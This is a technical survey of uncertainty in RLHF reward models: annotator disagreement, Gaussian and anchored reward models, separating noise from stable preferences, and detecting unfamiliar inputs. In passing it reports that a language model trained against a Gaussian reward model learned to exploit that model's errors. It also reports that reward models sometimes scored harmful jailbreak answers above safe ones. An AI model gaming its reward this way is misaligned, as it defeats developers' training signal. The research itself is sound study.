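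Noise can be useful when it comes from one person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if a single user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, many repeated comparisons reveal how strongly she prefers one response, because she chooses less consistently when she cares less. A 70/30 split in her answers would correctly indicate a margin of 0.85, but the same split in a crowd need not reflect the strength of anyone's preference. When users are unlabeled and may each provide only one comparison, there is "no hope to cluster users" and estimate rewards for each group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices from a mixed group cannot identify the distribution of preferences within it, and that identifying it takes rankings of three or more responses.

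In the 70/30 example, more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the loss of 5. An ensemble would classify the disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, but a developer could learn about the loss by asking annotators how much the choice matters to them. In Young's terms, uncertainty about the loss would be mechanism-reducible for a model with a variable for its size.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

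*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a small margin between the rewards for two responses was no better than chance at detecting disagreement among annotators. The paper used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual label so that the models could learn from the disagreement. They then measured how often the margin ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. The probability was 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

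The margin of 0.85 is based on the assumption that a large crowd judges one pair. A real reward model is trained on only a few labels per pair and has to generalize from other pairs. Training on all the labels made the MultiPref model less decisive, but it also lowered the average predicted probability on pairs where annotators agreed, from 0.79 to 0.67. Fang and colleagues also found smaller margins when training on vote proportions than on majority votes. The margins shrink, but evidently on pairs other than those where people disagree.

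Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each response. One version of their model outputs a mean and a variance. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced reward values, so the distribution can have several peaks. The spread represents how the response's value varies with hidden context. They stress that it does not represent uncertainty from limited data and would remain even with infinite data. The reward itself therefore has aleatoric uncertainty, contrary to the assumption in RewardUQ.

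Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The combined data did not indicate which criterion applied, so the criterion was hidden context. To measure its effect, they calculated the share of the variance in rewards that the responses explain. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but it was only 53% on the combined data, which shows that the model's output reflected the conflict even though the criteria were unlabeled.

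The conflict affects safety because harmful answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a system into giving such answers, often count as helpful. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. When Siththaranjan and colleagues compared average rewards from the version with fixed reward values, the rate was 32%. It fell to 13% only when they used the spread of the distribution, by scoring each response by its low end. This rule identified the more helpful response to harmless prompts with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

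### Why comparisons leave the scale open

In the mean-and-variance version, also called a Gaussian reward model, the value of a response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that A beats B is

**P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )**

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Training can now explain a close vote in two ways, with similar means or with large standard deviations.

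With this flexibility, comparisons can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1.35. The formula predicts that 70% will choose A. Multiplying all four numbers by ten doesn't change the prediction, because the factor cancels. The same is true for every pair of responses, so no number of comparisons can show whether the standard deviation is 1.35 or 13.5. Fang and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that different settings of the model predict exactly the same data. The Bradley-Terry formula avoids it by fixing the size of the noise in advance, without measuring it.

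The share of variance that Siththaranjan and colleagues measured does not depend on the scale of the rewards, and neither does a ranking of responses by the low end of each distribution. But a penalty proportional to the variance grows with the square of the scale, so changing the scale can reverse the order of two responses. This matters for rules such as the one that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives for penalizing uncertain rewards. Fang and colleagues also found that when they trained a Gaussian model on comparisons alone, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the spread partly duplicated the score.

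Recording how strongly annotators prefer a response, as well as which one they choose, can determine the scale. MultiPref annotators said whether they preferred a response significantly or only slightly, and could declare a tie. In the Gaussian model of Zhang and colleagues, a difference in value below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten would now make ties rare, so the rescaled model would no longer fit the data. This model detected divided pairs with a score of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry. It detects disagreement better than the margin does, but would still miss many disputes.

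### Two thresholds that fix the scale

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with information about single responses. Besides the comparisons, they use two yes-or-no labels for each response, which state whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Together these *anchor labels* amount to a rating of bad, normal or good. If a response has mean r and standard deviation s, the probability of exceeding threshold k is

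**qₖ = Φ( (r − τₖ) / s )**

Let zₖ be the number for which Φ(zₖ) = qₖ. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. These are two equations in two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other gives

**s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁**

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response exceeds 0 in 84% of judgments and 1 in 50%, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If another response exceeds 0 in only 69% of judgments and 1 in 50%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is again 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The threshold at 0 could not have fixed the scale alone, because multiplying the first response's mean and standard deviation by ten would leave 84% of judgments above 0. It would, however, raise the share above 1 from 50% to 82%.

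In simulations where Fang and colleagues knew the true means and standard deviations, the model with two anchors recovered both, but models trained only on comparisons did not. They also used four real datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM. None came with suitable anchor labels, so they generated labels using Skywork, an existing reward model, and two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each labeling model's scores.

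The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of the smallest models they trained, which have about a billion parameters. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6–58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7–73.5% |
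| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0–71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3–71.7% |

The Gaussian model without anchors did worse than Bradley-Terry on three of the four datasets. Adding anchors made up the loss in nearly every case, but gave a large improvement over Bradley-Terry only on MultiPref, where the small Bradley-Terry model scored below chance. With an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MultiPref was 72.6% for Bradley-Terry, 78.3% for the plain Gaussian model and 80.7% to 83.1% with anchors. On HelpSteer2 there was almost no gain, with 87.1% for Bradley-Terry, 88.2% for the plain Gaussian model and 87.6% to 88.8% with anchors.

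Fang and colleagues also report better-calibrated probabilities in most comparisons. The clearest example is the small PersonalLLM models, whose accuracy barely changed while the average squared error of their predicted probabilities fell from 0.239 with Bradley-Terry to 0.210 with Skywork anchors. The anchored reward models also remained more reliable than the plain Gaussian model when used to train a language model, which soon learned to exploit the Gaussian model's errors.

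It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from fixing the scale, because Skywork's labels also carry some of the judgment of a much stronger reward model, which scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. A fairer test would have given the Bradley-Terry and plain Gaussian models the same information. Copying cannot explain all of the improvement, though, since the eight-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with anchors from one of the DeepSeek judges reached 83.1%, while that judge scores 81.7% alone.

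A more serious problem is that the mathematics assumes that each anchor label is a fresh judgment of the response, so that the share of labels above a threshold reflects how much judgments vary. In the experiments, however, one AI system scores each response only once. Its labels can fix a scale, but they contain no information about whether people disagree. In PersonalLLM, even the "annotators" are ten reward models. The theorem shows that suitable anchors can identify the variance of human judgments, but none of the anchors in these experiments came from humans.

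### Careless people or divided people

Suppose developers did collect them, and the method worked perfectly. The model gives a response a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Everyone might value the response at 1 but judge it so erratically that their ratings vary by that much, or each person might be perfectly consistent but value it differently from others. Both groups would place the response above 0 in 69% of judgments and above 1 in 50%. Their comparisons between responses would also be the same, as long as people's opinions of different responses are independent.

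Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only how often each response is chosen. A 50/50 split could come from annotators who are all equally noisy, from two camps with stable, opposing preferences, or from annotators who have no preference but had to choose. Any test that uses only the choices to distinguish between two of these explanations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many choices it has. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no underlying preference, as in the third explanation.

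Averaging more labels is a sensible way to deal with careless annotation. If annotators instead fall into two camps with different preferences, the average may suit neither, and the system might do better to adapt to each user or ask what they want. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to individual preference, but they had to read the examples to find this out, because the variance would have been just as large if the annotators had been guessing. A developer can separate careless choices from real preferences by showing an annotator the same pair of responses again and checking whether she makes the same choice.

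## Telling noise from real differences in values

Suppose ten annotators each judge the same pair of responses five times. In a divided group, seven people choose A every time and three choose B every time. In a noisy group, everyone has a 70% chance of choosing A each time. Either way, about 35 of the 50 votes go to A. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance of the votes is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both groups.

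The groups differ in where that variance comes from:

**total variance = variance between people + average variance within a person**

If pᵢ is the probability that annotator i chooses A, the variance between people is the variance of pᵢ across annotators, and the variance within people is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In the divided group every pᵢ is 0 or 1, so all the variance is between people. In the noisy group every pᵢ is 0.7, so all the variance is within people. The table adds a mixed group, in which half the annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time. The last two columns assume annotators drawn from a large population with the same make-up.

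| Group | Total variance | Between people | Within a person | Two people disagree | One person changes her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| Noisy | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 42% | 42% |
| Mixed | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 42% | 34% |

Pairs of annotators disagree equally often in all three groups, so comparing labels from different people can't distinguish the groups. A few repeated labels from each person are enough to do so. If each annotator in the noisy group labels an item five times, any one of them has a 17% chance of giving the same answer every time, and the chance that all ten do is about one in 50 million.

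Comparing each annotator's average would be misleading, because luck alone will make some members of the noisy group choose A five times and others only twice. Saravanan and colleagues give a cleaner measure, which is the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with herself. They prove that this gap depends only on the variance between people, and is exactly twice that variance when votes are counted as 0 and 1. The gap is 42 percentage points in the divided group, zero in the noisy group and 8 points in the mixed one.

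This works only if an annotator's second judgment is a fresh one. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, a guess will look like a firm opinion. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. Annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators was modest, reaching 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from consistent differences between annotators. The same design would work for preferences, though they may be less stable than judgments of similarity.

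### What a second label adds

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this result. Its example is a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone will need a cast. The model gives a large set of scans a probability of 50%. Every scan in the set may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't, but the model can't tell which are which. With one label per scan, half the labels are "cast" in either case. With two independent labels per scan, the labels conflict half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

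Ordinary *calibration* doesn't distinguish the two cases. It requires that half of the scans to which the model assigns 50% turn out to need a cast, which is true in both. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) defines a stricter standard, *second-order calibration*, which also requires the model to estimate correctly how much the true probabilities vary among inputs it treats alike. This variation is zero for the ambiguous scans and as large as possible for the clear ones.

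Johnson and colleagues train a model to meet this standard by having it predict pairs of labels and letting it look at one label before it predicts the other. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from looking, as the title of the paper suggests. One that is missing something will change its prediction. The size of the change gives the variance of the true probability of a label y:

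**variance = p(y) × [ p(y again, having seen y) − p(y) ]**

For the clear scans this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for the ambiguous scans it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Johnson and colleagues prove, without assuming anything about how the world produces the labels, that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is second-order calibrated on single labels. In their tests, by contrast, an ensemble trained on many single labels became confident while fitting the wrong curve.

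Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels per input. Their *higher-order calibration* requires the model to correctly predict the mixture of true probabilities across a set of inputs. If it does, its aleatoric estimate equals the real aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the inputs that receive the same prediction. With k labels per input, the model can recover the first k moments of the mixture (its mean, its variance and so on). Two labels are therefore enough to measure uncertainty by variance, but entropy needs more. A second label is impossible to get for some outcomes, such as the course of a particular patient's illness, because they happen only once.

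The same formula separates the annotators, provided both labels come from one person. In the divided group, someone who has chosen A will always choose it again, so the variance is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21. In the noisy group, a person's first answer doesn't help predict her second, so the variance is zero. But Ahdritz and colleagues suggest collecting the labels from several experts, whom they treat as independent draws from one distribution. If two doctors disagree about a scan, the method counts the scan as ambiguous, even if they disagree only because one prescribes casts more readily. A second label separates the sources of variation only if the developer chooses the right person to give it. A label from a second doctor isolates what the model failed to detect in the scan, while a second label from the same doctor isolates what is peculiar to that doctor.

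### Guessing the cause from the content

Few preference datasets have the labels needed to compare how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares groups of annotators, reports that datasets keeping each person's labels are scarce. In MultiPref, four different people judged every pair, so it can be used to measure disagreement between people. PRISM collected ratings of chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. No two people rated the same item, but some happened to rate an item more than once, so PRISM can be used to measure how often people disagree with themselves. Neither dataset can be used to measure both rates for the same item.

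Without repeated labels, researchers have to infer the cause of a disagreement from its content. Zhang and colleagues did this for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset on which annotators disagreed. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs from each. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

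| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt is right | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too dangerous to answer | 16% | 0% |
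| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Answer against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal against refusal | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste or interpretation, and a minority are errors. They also call for different remedies. If the task is underspecified, the person who wrote the prompt could say what she meant. If people disagree about length, the right length depends on who will read the answer. A disagreement about a factual error calls for a more careful check.

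The classification is still a judgment by outsiders. The three authors who classified the new pairs agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement. More importantly, a difference in length between two responses does not show that anyone has a steady preference about length. An annotator might choose the long answer today and the short one tomorrow, and the pair would still be classified under verbosity.

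Reward models were mostly near chance at detecting these disagreements, as the previous section showed. Skywork, for example, gave the response it scored higher an 84% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, and still 76% on pairs that most of them called a tie. The best detector in the study predicted the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings, and scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2, where chance is 0.5.

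Language models acting as judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, one picked a winner for 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. In six cases, a model asked the user to clarify an underspecified prompt, and the judge marked five of those responses as losses. The sample is tiny, but training a system against such a judge would discourage it from asking for clarification.

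*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) proposes using the type of task to tell noise from signal. If annotators count the words in a document, a disagreement means somebody has miscounted. If they identify sexist or political language, they draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their disagreement carries information. Image classification lies in between, since some pictures are ambiguous.

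Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing people to agree by writing stricter rules. In one study of television violence, researchers worked so hard for high agreement that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The type of task gives a sensible first guess about whether disagreement across the whole task is noise. But Kraus and Kroll accept that subjective tasks contain noise too, and the type of task can't show which votes on a particular item are noise.

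How annotators read may also help distinguish noise from real differences in values. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, and it interprets this back-and-forth as a sign of indecision. Rereading a response was more common among annotators who agreed with others. Some disagreement may therefore come from people who are undecided.

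### Three labels per post

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried to rule out noise by using more detailed labels. They studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led to their choice. Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive," so they agreed that the post was harmful but disagreed about how bad it was.

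Annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, which one would not expect if carelessness had caused these splits. On a scale where 1 means identical words, the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some annotators highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that people probably draw the line between offense and hatred in different places.

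The highlights are good evidence that the annotators had read the posts. They are weaker evidence that each annotator applied a consistent standard, because a person can highlight the same insult twice and call it hateful one day and merely offensive the next. One vote from each of three people can't rule this out. If 70% of votes for a post are "hate speech," three annotators will split two to one 63% of the time, whether they hold different fixed views or are each inconsistent. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post aren't enough to distinguish different thresholds from noise, and that a lone dissenter may have misread the post.

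They also trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Its accuracy on divided posts was 54.5%, compared with 57.9% for a model trained on majority votes. This is only weak evidence that annotators lack steady standards, because the model averaged its 106 outputs before answering, which discards the individual differences it may have learned. Its confidence in wrong answers on divided posts did improve, falling from 71% to 50%.

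### Judgments that change when repeated

For decades, survey researchers have asked people the same question twice. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on some issues, people interviewed again months later gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He concluded that many had no opinion and had answered anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues apply this approach to the data used to train reward models and distinguish four kinds of annotation response.

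- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no preference. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
- A *constructed preference* is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from one person, who may have found it balanced at first and evasive later.
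- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task. One participant gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and probably had not read it the first time.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the person's values or tastes, and should survive repetition and rewording.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't show that genuine preferences are rare, because the search excluded everyone whose ratings had stayed the same. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment, not just the ratings. They called a case a non-attitude if they could not imagine a reasonable preference about the content, which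 helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were put in that category. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

The researchers also tested whether wording changes people's judgments, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 American annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. They chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. But annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, while the averages for the other two pairs barely differed. The annotators may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts that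 the researchers had missed.

Repeating a question can't show whether people disagree about values or interpret the question differently. Suppose the three people in the divided group who always choose B take "more helpful" to mean more comforting, and the other seven take it to mean more informative. Each person will answer consistently, so all the variance will lie between people, even though they may share the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the task. If different interpretations caused the disagreement, the developer should rewrite the instructions, since a system that adapted to each annotator would be adapting to a misunderstanding.

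A basic check of annotators' consistency would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. For a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would be enough to estimate, to within roughly four percentage points, how often annotators contradict themselves. That estimate would show how much of a dataset's disagreement is stable overall, but not whether a particular pair of responses divides people.

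### Removing noise or removing people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. These reversals are corrections if the excluded annotators were guessing, but if they had a different view of harm, the filter removed real disagreement from the data.

PluriHarms measures an annotator's inconsistency by how much her ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by how much they vary in random sets of her own ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how she rated. The study uses this measure because it has no repeated items, so it could not check whether people contradicted themselves.

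A careful annotator can get a high ratio. Suppose one person rates every prompt about self-harm at 90, while another rates a question about how to help a friend at 10 and a request for methods at 95. The second person's ratings vary far more within the theme, although she may be consistent and is arguably paying closer attention. The ratio partly measures whether someone judges by topic or by the details of the request.

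The filter also changes which opinions remain. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that the noise in the data is biased toward permissive verdicts. It is equally possible that permissive people make finer distinctions within a theme, in which case the filter removes their point of view. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that models adapted to individual annotators predicted harm ratings significantly better than models of the consensus. That would be hard to achieve if individual differences were only noise.

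The size of the effect is also uncertain. The simulation in the appendix repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two filters, since all 28 reversals would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 would be 18.6% of about 91. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also reverse some close verdicts, so the effect of filtering should be measured against that baseline.

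Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, and warn that it may discard valid judgments along with noise. Inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, and most people's ratings were more orderly than random grouping would predict. Age, politics, ethnicity and other recorded traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. That makes the filter less likely to exclude a particular demographic group, but it could still exclude permissive annotators, whatever their demographics. Filtering based on exact repeats of a question would be easier to defend, because someone who gives opposite answers to the same question has at least contradicted herself.

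### Whose preference counts

Researchers who separate noise from stable disagreement don't agree on what to call them. In *Subjective Logic Encodings*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) class both as aleatoric, treating disagreement between annotators as uncertainty inherent in the item and unreliable or unsure annotators as measurement noise. Ghafouri and colleagues call genuine disagreement aleatoric but unreliable answers epistemic. Vasilakes and colleagues tested their method of combining disagreement, unreliability and unsureness on artificial data because they knew of no real dataset that recorded all three.

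Neither label fits pluralism, in which people disagree because each holds a stable and considered preference. As with aleatoric uncertainty, collecting more votes doesn't help, since ten thousand more annotators from the divided group would still split 70/30. But a system that knows which annotator it is serving, and what she prefers, can predict her choice with certainty. Applying the entropy formula to people instead of models gives the same result. The vote carries 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and learning who cast it removes all of that uncertainty in the divided group and none in the noisy group.

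In the noisy group, however, more votes do help. The next answer remains unpredictable, but the developer can be increasingly confident that everyone leans toward A, which is usually what the developer wants to know. Treating the divided group the same way would produce a precise estimate of a preference that nobody holds.

If a system serves one person at a time, pluralism amounts to a missing fact about that person, which Young would call mechanism-reducible. But some decisions apply to everyone, such as which requests to refuse or what to tell a user the system knows nothing about. A developer could know every annotator's preferences exactly and still not know how to make these decisions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% favored equal treatment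 across race and religion. A larger survey would give more exact percentages but would not settle how a chatbot should answer a question about the policy.

The developer needs a rule for weighing people against each other, and different rules give different answers. A majority vote in the divided group selects A. A rule that maximizes average benefit selects B if the minority has enough to lose. Some developers may prefer to give any objector a veto, for example by refusing a request whenever someone considers it unsafe. More data can show how much each person would gain or lose, but not whether a large loss for three people outweighs a small gain for seven. Chua and colleagues note that work on social choice treats how to combine preferences as a normative decision.

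In the Malaysian study, the result depended heavily on how the researchers counted the judgments. When they picked a single winner per prompt, the responses labeled A looked dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C, though some of that lead may come from how they broke ties. When they instead counted every response that at least two of the three judges accepted, the totals were close, with 79 for A, 80 for B and 73 for C.

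## Unfamiliar inputs and the estimates meant to detect them

The disagreements described so far concern responses that people judged, but a reward model also has to score inputs unlike anything in its training data. Engineers rely on epistemic uncertainty to detect these inputs. In 2017, Kendall and Gal set out the standard expectation that epistemic uncertainty should rise far from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty should not. A high epistemic score would then indicate an unfamiliar input, while a high aleatoric score would indicate only that a familiar kind of input is noisy.

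Their own street-scene experiment supports only half of the claim about distance from the training data, since the aleatoric measure also more than doubled on indoor images. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls the claim misleading.

### Three kinds of detector

Ensembles can detect unfamiliar inputs because separately trained networks learn to make similar predictions on inputs like the training data. On other inputs their predictions may diverge, and the mutual-information term measures how much they disagree.

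Other detectors look at how a single network represents the input. The layer before the output turns an image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and images of the same class tend to have similar features. The Mahalanobis method, a common choice, records the average features μ꜀ of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how widely the features spread. A new input with features f gets the score

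**distance = minimum over classes c of (f − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ꜀)**

With only one feature, the score is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average, squared. If cats average 2 and dogs average 8 on that feature, both with a standard deviation of 1, an image at 2.5 scores 0.25 and an image at 5 scores 9. Related methods estimate the density of the training data around the input.

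The detectors that need the least computation are the predictor's own entropy and the probability it gives to its most likely class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report that such simple scores tend to match the best methods on standard benchmarks. By the textbook account they should work badly, since entropy can also be high on noisy inputs of a familiar kind.

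### How closely the two estimates track each other

If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, they should often rank inputs differently. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this with 19 methods on two labeled image datasets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For each of these twelve, the paper reports the rank correlation between the test images' aleatoric and epistemic scores, where 1 means the two scores put the images in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

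On ImageNet, the correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Kirchhof and colleagues later summarized the range as 0.8 to 0.999 and concluded that the two estimates capture the same uncertainty in practice.

Some of this correlation may be real. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model has less practice with them and should have more epistemic uncertainty about them as well. To see how much of the correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the estimated aleatoric uncertainty with the disagreement among human annotators, which had a correlation of at most 0.45 with the epistemic estimates. This limit is rough, because almost none of the methods' best scores correlated with the annotators' disagreement above 0.46. Stronger evidence is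 that the Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of an ordinary network had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so ImageNet itself doesn't make the two kinds of score correlate strongly.

The researchers also tested each estimate on the task meant for the other. They mixed ordinary test images with moderately corrupted copies and compared how well the two scores identified the corrupted ones. The aleatoric score almost always beat the epistemic score, and the epistemic score did notably well at predicting where annotators disagree. The textbook account predicts the reverse for unfamiliar inputs, though a degraded photograph of a dog is only mildly unfamiliar compared with a photograph of something the network has no class for.

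The Mahalanobis method detected the corrupted images best, but it was the only one trained on corruptions of that strength. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

Later work partly confirms the finding. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) deliberately used different methods for the two estimates and still found high correlations, up to 0.91 for one model. But high correlation is not inevitable. On three regression datasets, *HybridFlow* (2025) reports weaker correlations than standard training gives, and *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 in object tracking. A low correlation alone proves little, though, because two independent sets of random numbers would also have a low correlation.

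*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a better check: whether each estimate follows its own true uncertainty and stays unaffected by changes in the other. Two highly correlated estimates can pass this check if the true uncertainties rise and fall together in the data. But that doesn't explain a failure the paper reports in a pretrained model, where the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.312 in a model trained from scratch. The check requires data whose true uncertainty is known. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets for this purpose.

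### Why ignorance raises both scores

The aleatoric score is the average entropy of the plausible models' predictions, so it is only as accurate as their estimates of the noise. A model has no basis for estimating the noise in a kind of input it has never been trained on. Even perfect Bayesian reasoning produces the correlation, for example when an observer who starts by treating every possible bias as equally plausible tosses a two-headed coin and sees only heads.

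| Heads seen so far | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | True noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0 |

The coin is never noisy, yet most of the observer's uncertainty counts as aleatoric at every stage, and both scores fall as the tosses accumulate. If a familiar input is like the coin after 99 tosses and an unfamiliar one is like the coin before the first, the aleatoric score is 0.65 bits higher on the unfamiliar input, while the epistemic score is only 0.27 bits higher. This larger difference can make the aleatoric score easier to use for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

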